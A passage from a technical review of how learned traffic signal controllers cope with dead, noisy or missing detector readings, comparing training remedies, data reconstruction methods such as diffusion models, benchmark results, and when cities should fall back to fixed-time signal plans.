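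Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that their controller significantly outperforms both conventional methods in every failure scenario. For the version with dropout, the averages support this, but its lead over actuated control is small in the most important case, long whole-phase failures. The lead there is about 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 31 seconds between runs. Actuated control had the advantage of perfect detectors throughout, but it ran on the simulator's default settings, and a well-tuned version might have done better. Because its detectors never failed, the experiment doesn't show which method copes better with the same faults.

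Without dropout, failures in single lanes did less harm (259 seconds against 315) when they lasted ten times longer, an odd result that the paper doesn't explain.

Exposure to failures during training mattered too. Rodrigues and Azevedo found that a controller trained without failures was very unreliable, with extremely poor results in some runs. The figures for dropout therefore show what it adds to training with failures, not that it could replace such training.

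The work described above involved a single junction. In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) built a similar controller and found that sensor failures hurt its performance more in a network of 30 junctions than in a network of 3, even after they adjusted the traffic so that both networks started with similar queues.

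### Random variation and smoother decisions

Training with random detector failures is a narrow form of domain randomisation. This method changes the simulator's settings at random during training, including how people drive, how much traffic there is and how noisy the sensors are. The hope is that the real street will then be just one more variation. The training looks for the decision rule with the highest average score over all the settings:

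maximise E_μ [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ) ]

where μ is one random choice of settings and the inner part is the usual discounted sum of rewards.

Müller and Sabatelli tested domain randomisation and meta-learning on a model of a junction in Lemgo, Germany, with four streets and four pedestrian crossings. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which stood in for the real street. Domain randomisation and meta-learning, which prepares a controller to adapt to a new setting after a few updates, each performed better than the same learning algorithm with neither method. These results reflect all the differences between the two simulations combined, so they don't show how much either method helps with faulty readings in particular.

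Averaging across simulated sessions gives the least weight to rare, severe faults, which are the ones a city would most want to cover. If whole-phase failures occur in one session out of a hundred, training will favour a controller that adds 100 seconds of travel time in that session to save 2 seconds in each of the other 99. In a broader comparison, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sim2Signal* that the most effective remedies generally estimated what had changed, while domain randomisation tried to make the controller insensitive to it.

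Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, replaced random errors with a search for the worst one. For each observation o, their training looks for the small error δ that would change the controller's output most, and adds a penalty for the size of that change:

penalty(o) = max D( π(o + δ), π(o) ), over all errors δ no larger than ε

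Here π(o) is the controller's output, D measures the difference between two outputs, and ε is the maximum size of the error. The penalty pushes the controller towards decisions that change gradually with the readings. The researchers prove that such a controller's total reward with slightly wrong readings stays close to its total with correct ones, even if someone chose the errors to do harm.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated two-by-two grid of junctions. They trained the controllers under normal conditions, then exposed them to noisy readings, different car speeds, different traffic flows or a different road layout. The penalised controllers kept a steadier reward than ordinary ones. A version trained with random errors did well against random noise but poorly when car speeds changed, so training on one kind of disturbance didn't carry over to another. The researchers also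 trained each method ten times from different starting points. The best runs were equally good for all methods, but the penalty improved the bad ones. This is useful for a city, which will install one controller and can't count on getting the best of ten.

The protection covers small errors, such as a detector reporting a queue of 8 cars as 9. It does not cover a dead detector that reports 0 when 12 cars are waiting. A controller that barely reacted to a difference of 12 cars would tolerate that fault but control traffic badly.

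### Learning the spread of outcomes

An ordinary learned controller estimates the expected total reward of each choice. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of possible totals and how likely each one is. Suppose one choice always leads to a total of −50, while another leads to −20 four times out of five and −170 the fifth time, which also averages −50. An ordinary network learns the same value for both, but a distributional network also learns that the second choice has a one-in-five chance of −170.

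Shi and colleagues used this in a controller called RGLight, which still compares choices by their averages, as an ordinary controller does, and so doesn't try to avoid gambles. The researchers found that distributional training settled faster, and they suspect it is less sensitive to outliers. RGLight runs a distributional network and an ordinary one side by side, puts their estimates on a common scale, and adds them with weights of 40% and 60%.

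Both networks represent the road system as a graph in which every signal, lane, vehicle and permitted movement between lanes is a node. Information passes between neighbouring nodes. All the signals share the same learned weights, so a controller can train on small artificial road networks and then control the signals in a city that was not in its training.

The researchers trained the controllers on complete data, then tested them in simulations of part of Manhattan, with 75 signals, and part of Luxembourg, with 22. In the tests, some of the speeds and positions that vehicles should have reported were missing and reached the controller as zeros. The table compares each controller's travel times with those under fixed-time control, which uses no such data. IGRL is the ordinary graph-based controller on which RGLight builds, and GNN-TSC is a variant that works with lanes and leaves out individual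 vehicles.

| Controller | Luxembourg, 20% missing | Luxembourg, 60% missing | Manhattan, 20% missing | Manhattan, 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGLight | 25% shorter | 8% shorter | 49% shorter | 42% shorter |
| IGRL | 15% shorter | 10% longer | 48% shorter | 33% shorter |
| GNN-TSC | 14% shorter | 16% longer | 48% shorter | 28% shorter |

In Manhattan, the three controllers performed almost the same with 20% of the data missing but very differently with 60% missing. Testing them only on good data would not have revealed most of that difference. In Luxembourg, GNN-TSC was already performing worse than the timetable with 40% missing.

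These faults were milder than those in Rodrigues and Azevedo's study. Shi and colleagues assumed that a camera or other detector at the junction always registered which lane each vehicle was in, so a missing reading hid a vehicle's speed and position but could not remove the vehicle, or a whole queue, from the data. The missing-data tests also did not include a purely distributional controller, so RGLight's advantage could come from distributional learning or simply from combining two networks.

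### Unusual traffic is a different problem

Many papers on robust signal control test how a controller performs in traffic unlike its training data, rather than with faulty readings. In the notation o = O(s), unusual traffic changes the state s but the observation o is still accurate, whereas a sensor fault changes o without changing s.

Unusual traffic and faulty readings can call for opposite responses. Suppose the reported queue on one approach jumps from 5 cars to 25. The controller should give that approach more green time if a concert has just ended, but not if the detector is stuck. Training on varied traffic teaches a controller to act on unusual readings, while training on faults teaches it to rely on them less. Good performance in concert traffic is therefore not evidence that a controller will handle stuck detectors well, and might even be evidence that it won't.

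Tests by Kwesiga and colleagues show how far a controller's training carries over to unfamiliar traffic. The performance of a controller trained on one trip pattern declined on other patterns depending on how much they differed from it, on a scale where 0 means identical. At a difference of 0.22, the controller still beat actuated control on most movements. At 0.60, it caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic. A controller trained on three patterns still beat actuated control on most movements at 0.60, but it needed about 1,250 simulated hours to settle, compared with 500 for the first controller, and it slightly neglected two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used. The researchers leave imperfect data and sensor failures to future work.

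A controller trained on surges in demand can still lose most of its advantage over actuated control during one. Rodrigues and Azevedo multiplied the traffic from one direction by 2.5 for two hours to mimic the end of an event. The controller trained on such surges took 306 seconds and actuated control took 319, a lead of 4%, compared with 33% on a normal day. A controller without that training did significantly worse, and its results varied widely.

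They found a similar benefit from training on incidents, but in 2025 Nguyen and colleagues, a group that includes them both, found that it often disappears in larger networks. The 2025 study simulated networks of 3 to 21 junctions with two random incidents per hour. In many cases, controllers trained with incidents did worse during incidents than controllers trained without them. The researchers partly attribute this to the controllers learning the particular incidents they were trained on. In the 2019 study, the incident blocked the same approach at the same time in every session, so a controller could do well by learning that one case.

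Some learned controllers also performed worse than simple methods. In a three-junction corridor in Cologne, fixed-time control took 117 seconds during incidents, while the four learned controllers took between 127 and 190, even in their best stretches of training. Fixed-time control was also ahead there without incidents. But in the largest network, in Ingolstadt, the best learned controller took 263 seconds, compared with 309 for fixed-time control.

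The study gives a reason to test a controller on faults that differ in length, place and kind from those it was trained on, which the 2019 experiment on failing detectors didn't do. The study doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because it covers incidents and has no sensor faults. The detector failures in 2019 also affected different lanes at random times, which makes them harder to memorise than a fixed incident.

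The most recent method, distributionally robust training, concentrates on the worst case. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 11 patterns of traffic demand. Ordinary training maximises something close to a controller's average expected score across these patterns, while the new method tries to raise the lowest score without giving up the average. A second neural network picks a new mix of the patterns every ten minutes and earns a reward for the waiting time it causes. The signal controllers train against these mixes, and as they improve, the second network searches for the mixes they now handle worst.

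The researchers retrained four kinds of controller this way on a 25-junction grid and a 30-junction model of central Monaco. The average queue under the worst pattern fell by between 18% and 87% in the grid and between 3% and 74% in the Monaco model. All the controllers also improved on a twelfth pattern that was not used in training.

These gains are hard to interpret because the retrained controllers had also trained for longer. Ordinary training ran for a million steps, and retraining added 1,000 simulated sessions of 110 minutes each, or about 1.3 million further decisions. Average queues also fell, by 83% for one controller in the grid. Training that concentrates on the worst case would normally worsen average performance, so such a large improvement suggests that the original controllers may not have finished learning. Pei and colleagues plan to compare their method with longer ordinary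 training, and they also leave degraded sensors to later work. In principle, the second network could select patterns of detector failure in the same way it selects patterns of traffic.

At best, training on the right faults lets a controller make a reasonable choice without the lost reading, but it doesn't recover the length of the hidden queue. *MDRC* (2026) instead uses a diffusion model to repair the readings before they reach the controller. It also reports that existing robust controllers transfer poorly between cities.

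## Reconstructing missing or corrupted readings

Another approach, called state reconstruction, repairs the data and leaves the controller unchanged. Software between the detectors and the controller estimates actual traffic conditions from the remaining readings, and the controller acts on the estimate as if the detectors had reported it. A city could add this software to a controller it already owns, even one it cannot retrain. The drawback is that the controller can no longer distinguish measured queues from estimated ones.

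### Simple ways to fill a gap

Filling in missing values is called imputation, and the simplest methods need no neural network. *CTRL-FM* (2026), a study of long sensor outages, defines two of them. The historical average replaces a missing reading with the mean for the same sensor at the same time of the week. If a detector fails at 8:05 on a Tuesday, and its lane held 11 cars on average at that time on past Tuesdays, the software reports 11. The other method takes a weighted average of nearby sensors that still work:

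x̂ᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

Here xⱼ is the reading at working sensor j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of sensor j in estimating the reading at failed sensor i. If two neighbours report 12 and 6 cars and the first has twice the weight of the second, the estimate is (2 × 12 + 6) / 3 = 10.

Filling in a missing reading with the sensor's historical average ignores current events, such as a crash that happened this morning. An average of current readings from neighbouring sensors can reflect the crash if the queue reaches a working sensor, but it misses anything that happens only at the failed one.

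*Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (Sunesh, Ma and Nilol, 2026) measured how accurately different methods fill gaps in traffic data. The researchers took a year of speeds from 147 loop detectors in Seattle, hid 300 stretches of data and used each method to fill them in. Repeating the last reading before the gap gave a root-mean-square error of 7.4 mph. Drawing a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap gave 5.0 mph. A state-space model, which explains all the speeds through 20 hidden quantities that change gradually, gave 4.3 mph. The best of nine neural networks reached 4.1 mph with 37.6 million parameters. A refined state-space model reached 4.2 mph with fewer than 29,000, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

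These figures are optimistic for signal control because the straight-line and state-space estimates both use readings from after the gap, which a controller doesn't have when it must choose a phase. Of the simple methods, only repeating the last reading would work unchanged at a live junction, and it had the largest error.

Most imputation methods also assume that gaps are unrelated to traffic conditions. Sunesh and colleagues tested this by predicting which detectors would stop reporting next. Using only the observed data, their method ranked a detector that stopped reporting above one that didn't 68.5% of the time. Adding the model's estimate of the traffic raised this to 78.4%, so the outages depended partly on traffic conditions. If detectors fail more often in unusual traffic, a historical average will fill many of those gaps with values typical of ordinary traffic. In Seattle, accounting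 for the link between outages and traffic reduced the error of the state-space estimates only slightly, from 4.3 to 4.2 mph.

### Junctions without sensors

Some junctions have never had a sensor, so they have no past readings to average. Cities usually run them on a timetable. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Traffic Signal Control under Missing Data*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learned controller could run them using estimated readings instead.

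One study estimated the number of vehicles at an unmeasured junction by averaging the counts reported by neighbouring junctions one time step earlier, since most of those vehicles would soon arrive there. It also tried a neural network, but the simple average gave steadier results.

An estimated state is enough to control a junction. A network trained at junctions with sensors can take the estimate as its input and choose a phase. Training at the unmeasured junction needs a reward as well, and the reward in this study was the negative of the total queue, which nobody had measured there. The researchers therefore trained a second network, g, at the measured junctions to predict the reward from the state s and the chosen phase a, by minimising

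average of ( g(s, a) − r )²

where r is the true reward. At an unmeasured junction, g received the estimated state and supplied an estimated reward.

The table gives average travel times in seconds. In the first column of results, learned controllers ran the measured junctions and a timetable ran the others. In the other two columns, one shared network ran every junction. The version with imputed rewards also kept updating its reward network during training and used that network to train further on stored situations.

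| Network and share of junctions unmeasured | Timetable at unmeasured junctions | Imputed states | Imputed states and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, 6.25% | 337 | 331 | 330 |
| Hangzhou, 12.5% | 363 | 331 | 331 |
| Hangzhou, 18.75% | 370 | 332 | 359 |
| Hangzhou, 25% | 396 | 332 | 331 |
| Artificial grid, 6.25% | 641 | 351 | 326 |
| Artificial grid, 12.5% | 600 | 399 | 361 |
| Artificial grid, 18.75% | 638 | 808 | 568 |
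| Artificial grid, 25% | 574 | 661 | 540 |
| New York, 6.25% | 286 | 201 | 193 |
| New York, 12.5% | 727 | 216 | 210 |
| New York, 18.75% | 913 | 241 | 220 |
| New York, 25% | 1,013 | 415 | 317 |

With a timetable at every junction, the time was 609 seconds in Hangzhou, 714 in the artificial grid and 1,100 in New York. New York has 48 junctions, while Hangzhou and the grid have 16 each, so 25% in either of those two is four junctions.

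In Hangzhou, imputation made up for almost all of the loss of sensors. Mei and colleagues conclude that imputation works better than running only the unmeasured junctions on a timetable in all three networks. Their results support this when they imputed both states and rewards. When they imputed only states, imputation did worse than that partial timetable on the artificial grid with three or more unmeasured junctions. With exactly three, it also did worse than running every junction on a timetable.

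The success of training on imputed rewards also depended on junctions sharing a network. When each junction trained its own, the networks at unmeasured junctions learned from estimates alone. With a quarter of the junctions unmeasured, trips took 653 seconds in Hangzhou and 1,332 in New York with separate networks, longer than under fixed-time control in both cities. A shared network also learns from junctions with real readings, which probably keeps errors in the estimates from dominating its training.

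In all these tests, every unmeasured junction had measured neighbours. When the researchers left two adjacent junctions unmeasured, every method that relied on neighbours' data got worse, though most still beat fixed-time control.

### How a diffusion model works

Averages use little of the information in past data about how readings relate to each other. For example, a queue of ten cars at a red light doesn't vanish in ten seconds, and two lanes that serve the same movement tend to fill together. A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, learns such patterns by removing noise that has been added to good data.

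Training starts with a set of good readings, x₀. The software adds random noise in steps, and after k steps the readings have become

xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where ε is the random noise and ᾱₖ is a number that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as k grows. Early on, xₖ is almost the original. By the end it is almost pure noise.

A neural network then receives xₖ, the step number and some context, such as recent readings and the last phase, and estimates the noise. The software knows the right answer because it added the noise itself, so it can adjust the network after each attempt. Once the network has an estimate ε̂, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean readings:

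x̂₀ = ( xₖ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε̂ ) / √ᾱₖ

Suppose the software scales queues so that 20 cars count as 1, and the true queue is 10 cars, which scales to 0.5. If ᾱₖ is 0.64 and the noise is 1, the noisy reading is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, or 20 cars. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the repaired reading is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, or 11.5 cars. In practice, the software removes a little of the noise, estimates again and repeats until none should be left, rather than relying on one large correction.

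To clean a corrupted reading, the software treats it as a partly noisy xₖ and runs the same steps. A missing reading starts as pure noise. At every step, the software restores the measured readings and lets the network change only the missing ones, which gradually come to fit the rest.

The method can help even when a falsified report doesn't resemble random noise, because each step moves the readings towards combinations that were common in training, and a crude falsification is uncommon. But a real queue after a crash is uncommon too, so the method can also make the queue look smaller than it is.

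Diffusion is one of several ways to handle gaps and wrong values together. *A Spatio-Temporal Online Robust Tensor Recovery Approach for Streaming Traffic Data Imputation* (2025) instead uses tensor recovery to repair data as they arrive. In its examples from Hangzhou, the reconstructed values stay close to the true readings despite missing data and outliers.

### Repair and control in one model

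*DiffLight* (2024) uses diffusion both to repair the data and to choose signal phases, so it replaces the controller. Its diffusion model fills in missing observations and generates the traffic that should follow, favouring high rewards where rewards are known. A second network then works out which phase would lead from the present traffic to the generated traffic. Junctions also share their generated observations with one another. The system learns from recorded data that contain gaps, without experiments on a street or in a simulator.

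In one simulation of Hangzhou, average travel time was 284 seconds with complete data, 304 with half the readings missing at random, and 326 with 70% missing. At 90% missing it rose to 878, presumably because too few readings were left to estimate the rest.

The largest test used 48 junctions in New York. The table compares *DiffLight* with the best of six other methods in each condition. Times are in seconds.

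| Missing data | DiffLight | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of readings | 183 | 186 |
| 30% of readings | 245 | 226 |
| 50% of readings | 267 | 446 |
| 3 whole junctions | 197 | 242 |
| 6 whole junctions | 315 | 471 |
| 9 whole junctions | 351 | 929 |
| 12 whole junctions | 455 | 846 |

DiffLight's advantage was large when much of the data was missing, but with 30% of readings missing, three other methods beat it. Those methods had trained on complete data and had their gaps filled by averaging neighbours' readings, so the test doesn't show how they would do with a better way of filling gaps. Mei and colleagues' controller took 317 seconds with 12 of New York's 48 junctions unmeasured, against DiffLight's 455. The two results aren't directly comparable, because that controller could train in the simulator and the missing junctions may have been different, but they are a reason not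 to assume that the newer, more elaborate method is better.

DiffLight also performed worse when an unmeasured junction had no measured neighbours. With four Hangzhou junctions unmeasured, average travel time was 302 seconds when each had measured neighbours and 344 seconds when one of them had none.

### Repair as an add-on

*RobustLight* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing controller and puts a diffusion model in front of it. The model handles both noise and missing data, and it trains while the system runs. The largest reported improvement in recovery over the baseline was 50.43%.

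RobustLight needs a separate model for each city. *MDRC*, a September 2026 paper with the same first author, Mingyuan Li, reports that RobustLight took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to fill in missing readings, which is too long for a controller that updates every second. Its own method skips most of the intermediate diffusion steps and takes 73 to 86 milliseconds. It also uses meta-learning across several cities, so the model needs few examples from a new one.

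In the paper's headline results, average travel time was 6.8% lower than with RobustLight when readings contained random or deliberately misleading errors, and 12.8% lower when sensors failed. The reductions were often far larger compared with no repair at all.

MDRC's 12.8% improvement over RobustLight comes almost entirely from severe failures. The figure matches the difference in total travel time across 20 tests, in which each junction lost the sensors on either one or two of its four approaches. Overall, MDRC was about 1% slower than RobustLight when one approach lost its sensors and about 20% faster when two did.

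A city with half its sensors out can also return to running its signals on a timetable. The table shows average travel times in seconds when sensor data is missing from two of four approaches. MaxPressure is a simple rule that favours movements with long queues behind the signal and short ones beyond it, while MPLight and CoLight are learned controllers. The numbered rows are different traffic patterns in the same city.

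| Traffic pattern | Fixed-time control | MaxPressure with MDRC | MPLight with MDRC | CoLight with MDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 428 | 432 | 867 | 649 |
| Jinan 2 | 369 | 912 | 559 | 322 |
| Jinan 3 | 383 | 371 | 655 | 307 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 496 | 440 | 395 | 415 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 407 | 350 | 355 | 352 |

Without repair, all three controllers did worse than the timetable in every case. With MDRC, they beat it in 9 of 15 cases, including all six in Hangzhou. The timetable did better in the other six, and in Jinan 2 MaxPressure with MDRC took more than twice as long as the timetable. When only one approach had failed, every repaired controller beat the timetable. Repair therefore looks most useful for partial failures, and a city would need to know in advance when to stop relying on it.

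Repairing sensor data can also lengthen travel times. At the higher of two levels of one kind of random error, travel time under MaxPressure in Jinan 2 was 307 seconds with the errors left in and 321 after MDRC cleaned the data. In a Hangzhou test with noisy readings, travel time under CoLight was 513 seconds without repair and 684 with a repair model trained only on Jinan data. Adapting that model on 100 Hangzhou samples reduced the time to 354 seconds. A city that installed a repair model from elsewhere without adapting it to local data could make its traffic worse.

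More data from the new city doesn't always solve the problem. On a New York network of 192 junctions with a quarter of the sensor data missing, MDRC without local training did worse than RobustLight. The researchers suspect that their controller, which passes information between junctions, spread errors from a few junctions whose data was badly repaired. With local samples, MDRC took 1,091 seconds, against 1,119 with no repair.

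### Faults that nobody flags

MDRC repairs data only after something else has flagged it as suspect. In most of the experiments, the researchers applied the repair directly to readings they knew to be bad, so they could measure its performance separately from that of any fault detector. In real traffic, the result depends on both the detector and the repair, and standard fault checks miss many plausible errors.

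In a partial test of this problem in the paper's appendix, half the sensor channels failed. A simulated fault detector found either 60% or 80% of these failures, and MDRC repaired the detected channels. The undetected ones reached the controller as zeros. In Jinan, average travel time fell from 704 seconds with no repair to 485 seconds at 60% detection and 386 seconds at 80%. In Hangzhou, even with local training, it fell from 667 seconds to 585 and 536 seconds at the same detection rates.

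So repair still helps when some faults go unnoticed. But in the paper's main tests, fixed-time control took 428 seconds in Jinan and 496 seconds in Hangzhou, so of these four results, only the 386-second one is faster than fixed-time control.

Undetected zeros do as much damage as before, because the repair doesn't change the controller. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) similarly criticizes imputation in traffic forecasting for cleaning the data but leaving the forecasting model just as sensitive to gaps. Training the controller to tolerate faults could compensate for some of the faults the repair misses, so it makes sense to combine the two.

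The simulated fault detector never raised a false alarm, but a real one would. Each false alarm replaces a correct reading with an estimate, which is likely to do the most harm when traffic is unusual.

### Real detectors and a real signal controller

Unlike most work in this field, *MDRC* uses real equipment. One experiment took an hour of morning-peak data from a junction in an unnamed city, with one reading a second from each of 12 detector channels. The researchers switched off half the channels in the recording and used MDRC to rebuild them from the other half, the four previous sets of readings, and the last signal phase. It used no later data, so the same calculation could run live.

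The rebuilt readings were much closer to the true ones than the data with the gaps left in, and a model adapted to the junction did better than an unadapted one. But leaving the gaps in is an easy standard to beat, and it would have been more informative to compare the model with repeating each channel's last good reading or using its usual value for that time of day. Because the experiment used recorded traffic, it couldn't test how the lights would have responded to the rebuilt data or how the traffic would then have responded to the lights.

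The other experiment connected four roadside radars, a small computer at the junction, a server and a commercial signal controller, and ran them for 9.16 hours. The system was due to decide once a second and did so 99.79% of the time, missing 69 of 32,388 decisions. It never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. The commercial controller kept its own limits on phases and timing throughout.

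This nine-hour run provides evidence about timing and availability. The log covers the path from the radars to the controller. The researchers timed MDRC's calculation separately, at about 28 milliseconds, and the rest of the path takes 10, for a total of 38. The run therefore doesn't show MDRC reconstructing readings from failed radars while traffic depended on the result, and the paper gives no data on crashes, near misses or delays at the junction. A claim that the system makes streets safer would need that kind of evidence.

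Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALight* that a separate reconstruction step adds processing before each decision. RobustLight's full second was a real obstacle, but MDRC needed only 86 milliseconds in its slowest gap-filling test, a small delay when decisions are a second or more apart.

Hu and colleagues skip reconstruction and give each controller selected information from adjacent junctions. On two Hangzhou road networks, this outperformed the other learned controllers they tested. How junctions share information seems to matter a lot. Mei and colleagues had simply given the controller at an unmeasured junction its neighbours' readings, and its training did not converge once more than 6.25% of junctions were unmeasured.

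### When a plausible estimate is wrong

Good reconstructions are hard to distinguish from real data. *Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026) filled day-long gaps in road sensor records. The reconstructed data kept the daily traffic pattern and, on a Bay Area network, many of the missing day's congestion slowdowns. In a plot of all the sensors together, the filled blocks were indistinguishable from the recorded data.

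This is a success for the method, but it means that nobody can judge an estimate by how natural it looks. Nobody could tell from the estimates alone that the method had left out congestion dips. Averaging over many gaps also hides large errors. In Seattle, the refined state-space model had a mean error of 3.2 mph per outage, but in one outage out of twenty the error was above 8.2 mph.

Suppose a lane usually holds six cars at 8:05, but its detector fails on a morning when a broken-down van has left 20 cars waiting. If the queue hasn't reached any other detector, the remaining readings look normal, so a historical average and a diffusion model will both probably estimate a queue of about six cars. No method can do much better from those readings, because they are the same with or without the van.

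When a broken detector reports zero vehicles in a lane, replacing the zero with an estimate of six may lead to a better decision, since the lane gets at least some green time. But a fault check will eventually flag a lane that reports zero all through the morning peak. If the software stores plausible estimates in place of those zeros without marking them, the data will pass the check, and the people who would fix the detector may not find out that it is broken.

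A diffusion model could give some warning that a reconstruction is unreliable. It produces different reconstructions from different random noise, and a wide spread among them suggests that the remaining readings don't determine the missing ones. But MDRC passes only one reconstruction to the controller. The spread wouldn't have revealed the van anyway, because the model's reconstructions vary only within the range of mornings it has learned.

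## How the remedies compare in common tests and in the field

Researchers usually test a remedy for bad data on their own road networks, with faults they chose themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. *CoordLight* (2026), for example, reports that sensor noise with a standard deviation of up to 30 metres raised average travel time by at most just over 2%. But this kind of noise shifts a car's recorded position along its lane, and the car is presumably still counted, while a failed detector can leave a whole queue out of the data.

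Al Rafi and colleagues put 18 remedies through the same tests in Sim2Signal, a benchmark they published in September 2026. No remedy for bad readings helped everywhere, and when detectors were dead, doing nothing was often better.

### Four mismatches between simulator and street

The controllers trained in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and then ran in another, SUMO, which stood in for the real street. The ten road networks came from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. Each place supplied one single junction and one group of 3 to 16 junctions. The researchers first adjusted the simulators until a controller's average travel time differed by about 19 seconds at most between the two. Then they introduced one kind of mismatch at a time:

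- Observation: readings were noisy, detectors were dead, or detectors covered only a short stretch of road.
- Action: a phase change took effect 20 to 60 seconds late, as it can where signals show a countdown, or the rules of a real signal plan blocked it.
- Traffic: vehicles accelerated and braked differently, as they do in rain or snow.
- Reward: the score included goals the controller had not trained for, such as lower emissions or fairness between approaches. (The first fairness score rated gridlock as fair, because no approach was getting any traffic through, and the researchers had to correct it.)

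Late phase changes did the most harm but were among the easiest problems to fix. The best remedies predicted traffic conditions at the moment the change would take effect. They recovered most of the loss even though they assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the true delay was up to 60. Limiting the controller to the phases the plan allowed helped with blocked changes.

Both fixes rely on information a city has, namely the permitted changes listed in the signal plan and the rough length of a countdown. But when readings are bad, the software first has to work out what is wrong.

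### Noise, short detection zones and dead detectors

Observation tests made up 2,240 of the benchmark's 3,760 runs and covered six remedies. Two were domain randomisation and reconstruction by a neural network. The other four compress the readings into a set of numbers that should stay much the same when the readings are corrupted.

Reconstruction left the smallest typical loss, but how often it helped depended on the fault. The table covers DQN, a controller that estimates the value of each phase much as Rodrigues and Azevedo's does. Each row has 40 cases, from ten networks at four severity levels.

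| Fault | Reconstruction beat no remedy | At least one of the six beat no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 31 | 35 |
| Short detection zones | 32 | 39 |
| Dead detectors | 18 | 22 |
| All three together | 32 | 37 |

The last column is generous, because a city has to choose its remedy in advance.

Short detection zones did the most harm of the three separate faults. In the calibrated simulation, a queued car takes up about 5 metres, so a detector that covers 10 metres registers two cars whether the queue is two cars long or twenty. This hardly matters on a quiet road. Average travel time rose only from 36 to 38 seconds at the single junction in Ingolstadt, but from 359 to 1,558 seconds on the much more congested 16-junction Hangzhou network. Even with 100-metre zones, average travel time in Hangzhou was 800 seconds with the best remedy, compared with 559 under fixed-time control.

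Noise affected some controllers far more than others. At the single junction in Bullhead City, DQN took 127 seconds with good readings and 1,448 seconds at the second-highest noise level. Every remedy brought that down to between 135 and 168 seconds. But PressLight, the benchmark's other learned controller, took only 138 seconds at the same noise level without any remedy.

The simple MaxPressure rule also did well at that noise level and was faster than untreated DQN on eight of the ten networks. It did worse with dead detectors. On the three-junction Cologne network, MaxPressure took 1,257 seconds when each detector had a 5% chance of being dead, while untreated DQN took 144. A likely reason is that the next noisy reading may correct the last, whereas a dead detector hides the same queue for the whole hour.

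### Why remedies backfired with dead detectors

In the dead-detector tests, each lane's detector had a 5%, 20%, 50% or 70% chance of reporting zero for the whole simulated hour, with 50% and 70% serving as stress tests. Al Rafi and colleagues based the four levels on field studies, including a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops in which 25% sent no data.

Dead detectors had the smallest typical effect of the three faults, which partly explains why the remedies did badly. When a few detectors failed, a controller with no remedy often lost only a few seconds. A remedy could therefore save little time, and it could easily lose more than those few seconds by changing the controller's decisions.

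The training may also have been a poor match for some of the tests. Domain randomisation combined noise, dead detectors and short detection zones in every training session, and the other remedies learned from similar mixtures. These remedies helped in most of the tests that combined all three faults. Training on failures helped Rodrigues and Azevedo's controllers, which were tested on the same kind of failure, so the two results are compatible. However, a city can't count on knowing which faults will occur.

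The remedies worked better with PressLight than with DQN. On the five single junctions, at least one remedy improved on using none in 17 of 20 dead-detector cases with PressLight, compared with 10 of 20 with DQN. Across the benchmark's travel-time tests, the two controllers' losses after the best remedy were within a factor of two of each other in 76% of cases. Most of the larger differences were in the observation tests.

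### One junction in Tempe

The next table gives average travel times in seconds at the single junction in Tempe. The best remedy in each row is the one of the six with the shortest travel time.

| Chance that each detector is dead | DQN, no remedy | DQN, best remedy | PressLight, no remedy | PressLight, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 154 | 158 | 172 | 173 |
| 20% | 154 | 161 | 169 | 169 |
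| 50% | 155 | 233 | 236 | 208 |
| 70% | 370 | 815 | 425 | 229 |

Fixed-time control took 198 seconds throughout.

With about half its detectors dead, untreated DQN took 155 seconds, only 4 more than with all of them working. With 70% dead, it took 370 seconds, nearly twice as long as the timetable. A city running DQN here should therefore have switched to the timetable when between about 50% and 70% of detectors were dead, and one running PressLight when between 20% and 50% were.

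At 50%, even the best remedy made DQN slower than the timetable, so using one would have changed the decision about DQN for the worse. For PressLight at 70%, the best remedy cut travel time by almost half, but the timetable was still 31 seconds faster.

These results come from a single random draw of dead lanes, so DQN's 155 seconds may depend as much on which detectors failed as on how many. Another draw could move the switching point.

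### When to switch to a timetable

Across the ten networks, untreated DQN beat fixed-time control on nine at the 5% level, seven at 20%, four at 50% and one at 70%. A rule such as "switch to fixed-time control when half the detectors are dead" would often be wrong. At the single junction in Hangzhou, DQN took 400 seconds even at the 5% level, against 277 for fixed-time control. At the one in Cologne, DQN beat fixed-time control at every level and was slightly faster at 70% (93 seconds) than at 5% (103 seconds). One dead detector on a busy approach can matter more than several on quiet ones.

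Performance can also collapse without much warning. At the Bullhead City junction, DQN took 168 seconds at the 20% level and 2,499 seconds at 50%. The number of vehicles getting through in the hour fell from 1,348 to 53. An operator who waited for delays to build up gradually might have switched too late.

A better trigger would depend on which detectors have failed, and a city could work out in advance which failures should set it off. A junction with 12 lane detectors has 12 possible single failures and 66 possible pairs, few enough to simulate them all. The signal system would still need a way to identify failed detectors promptly, because the standard overnight checks are too slow.

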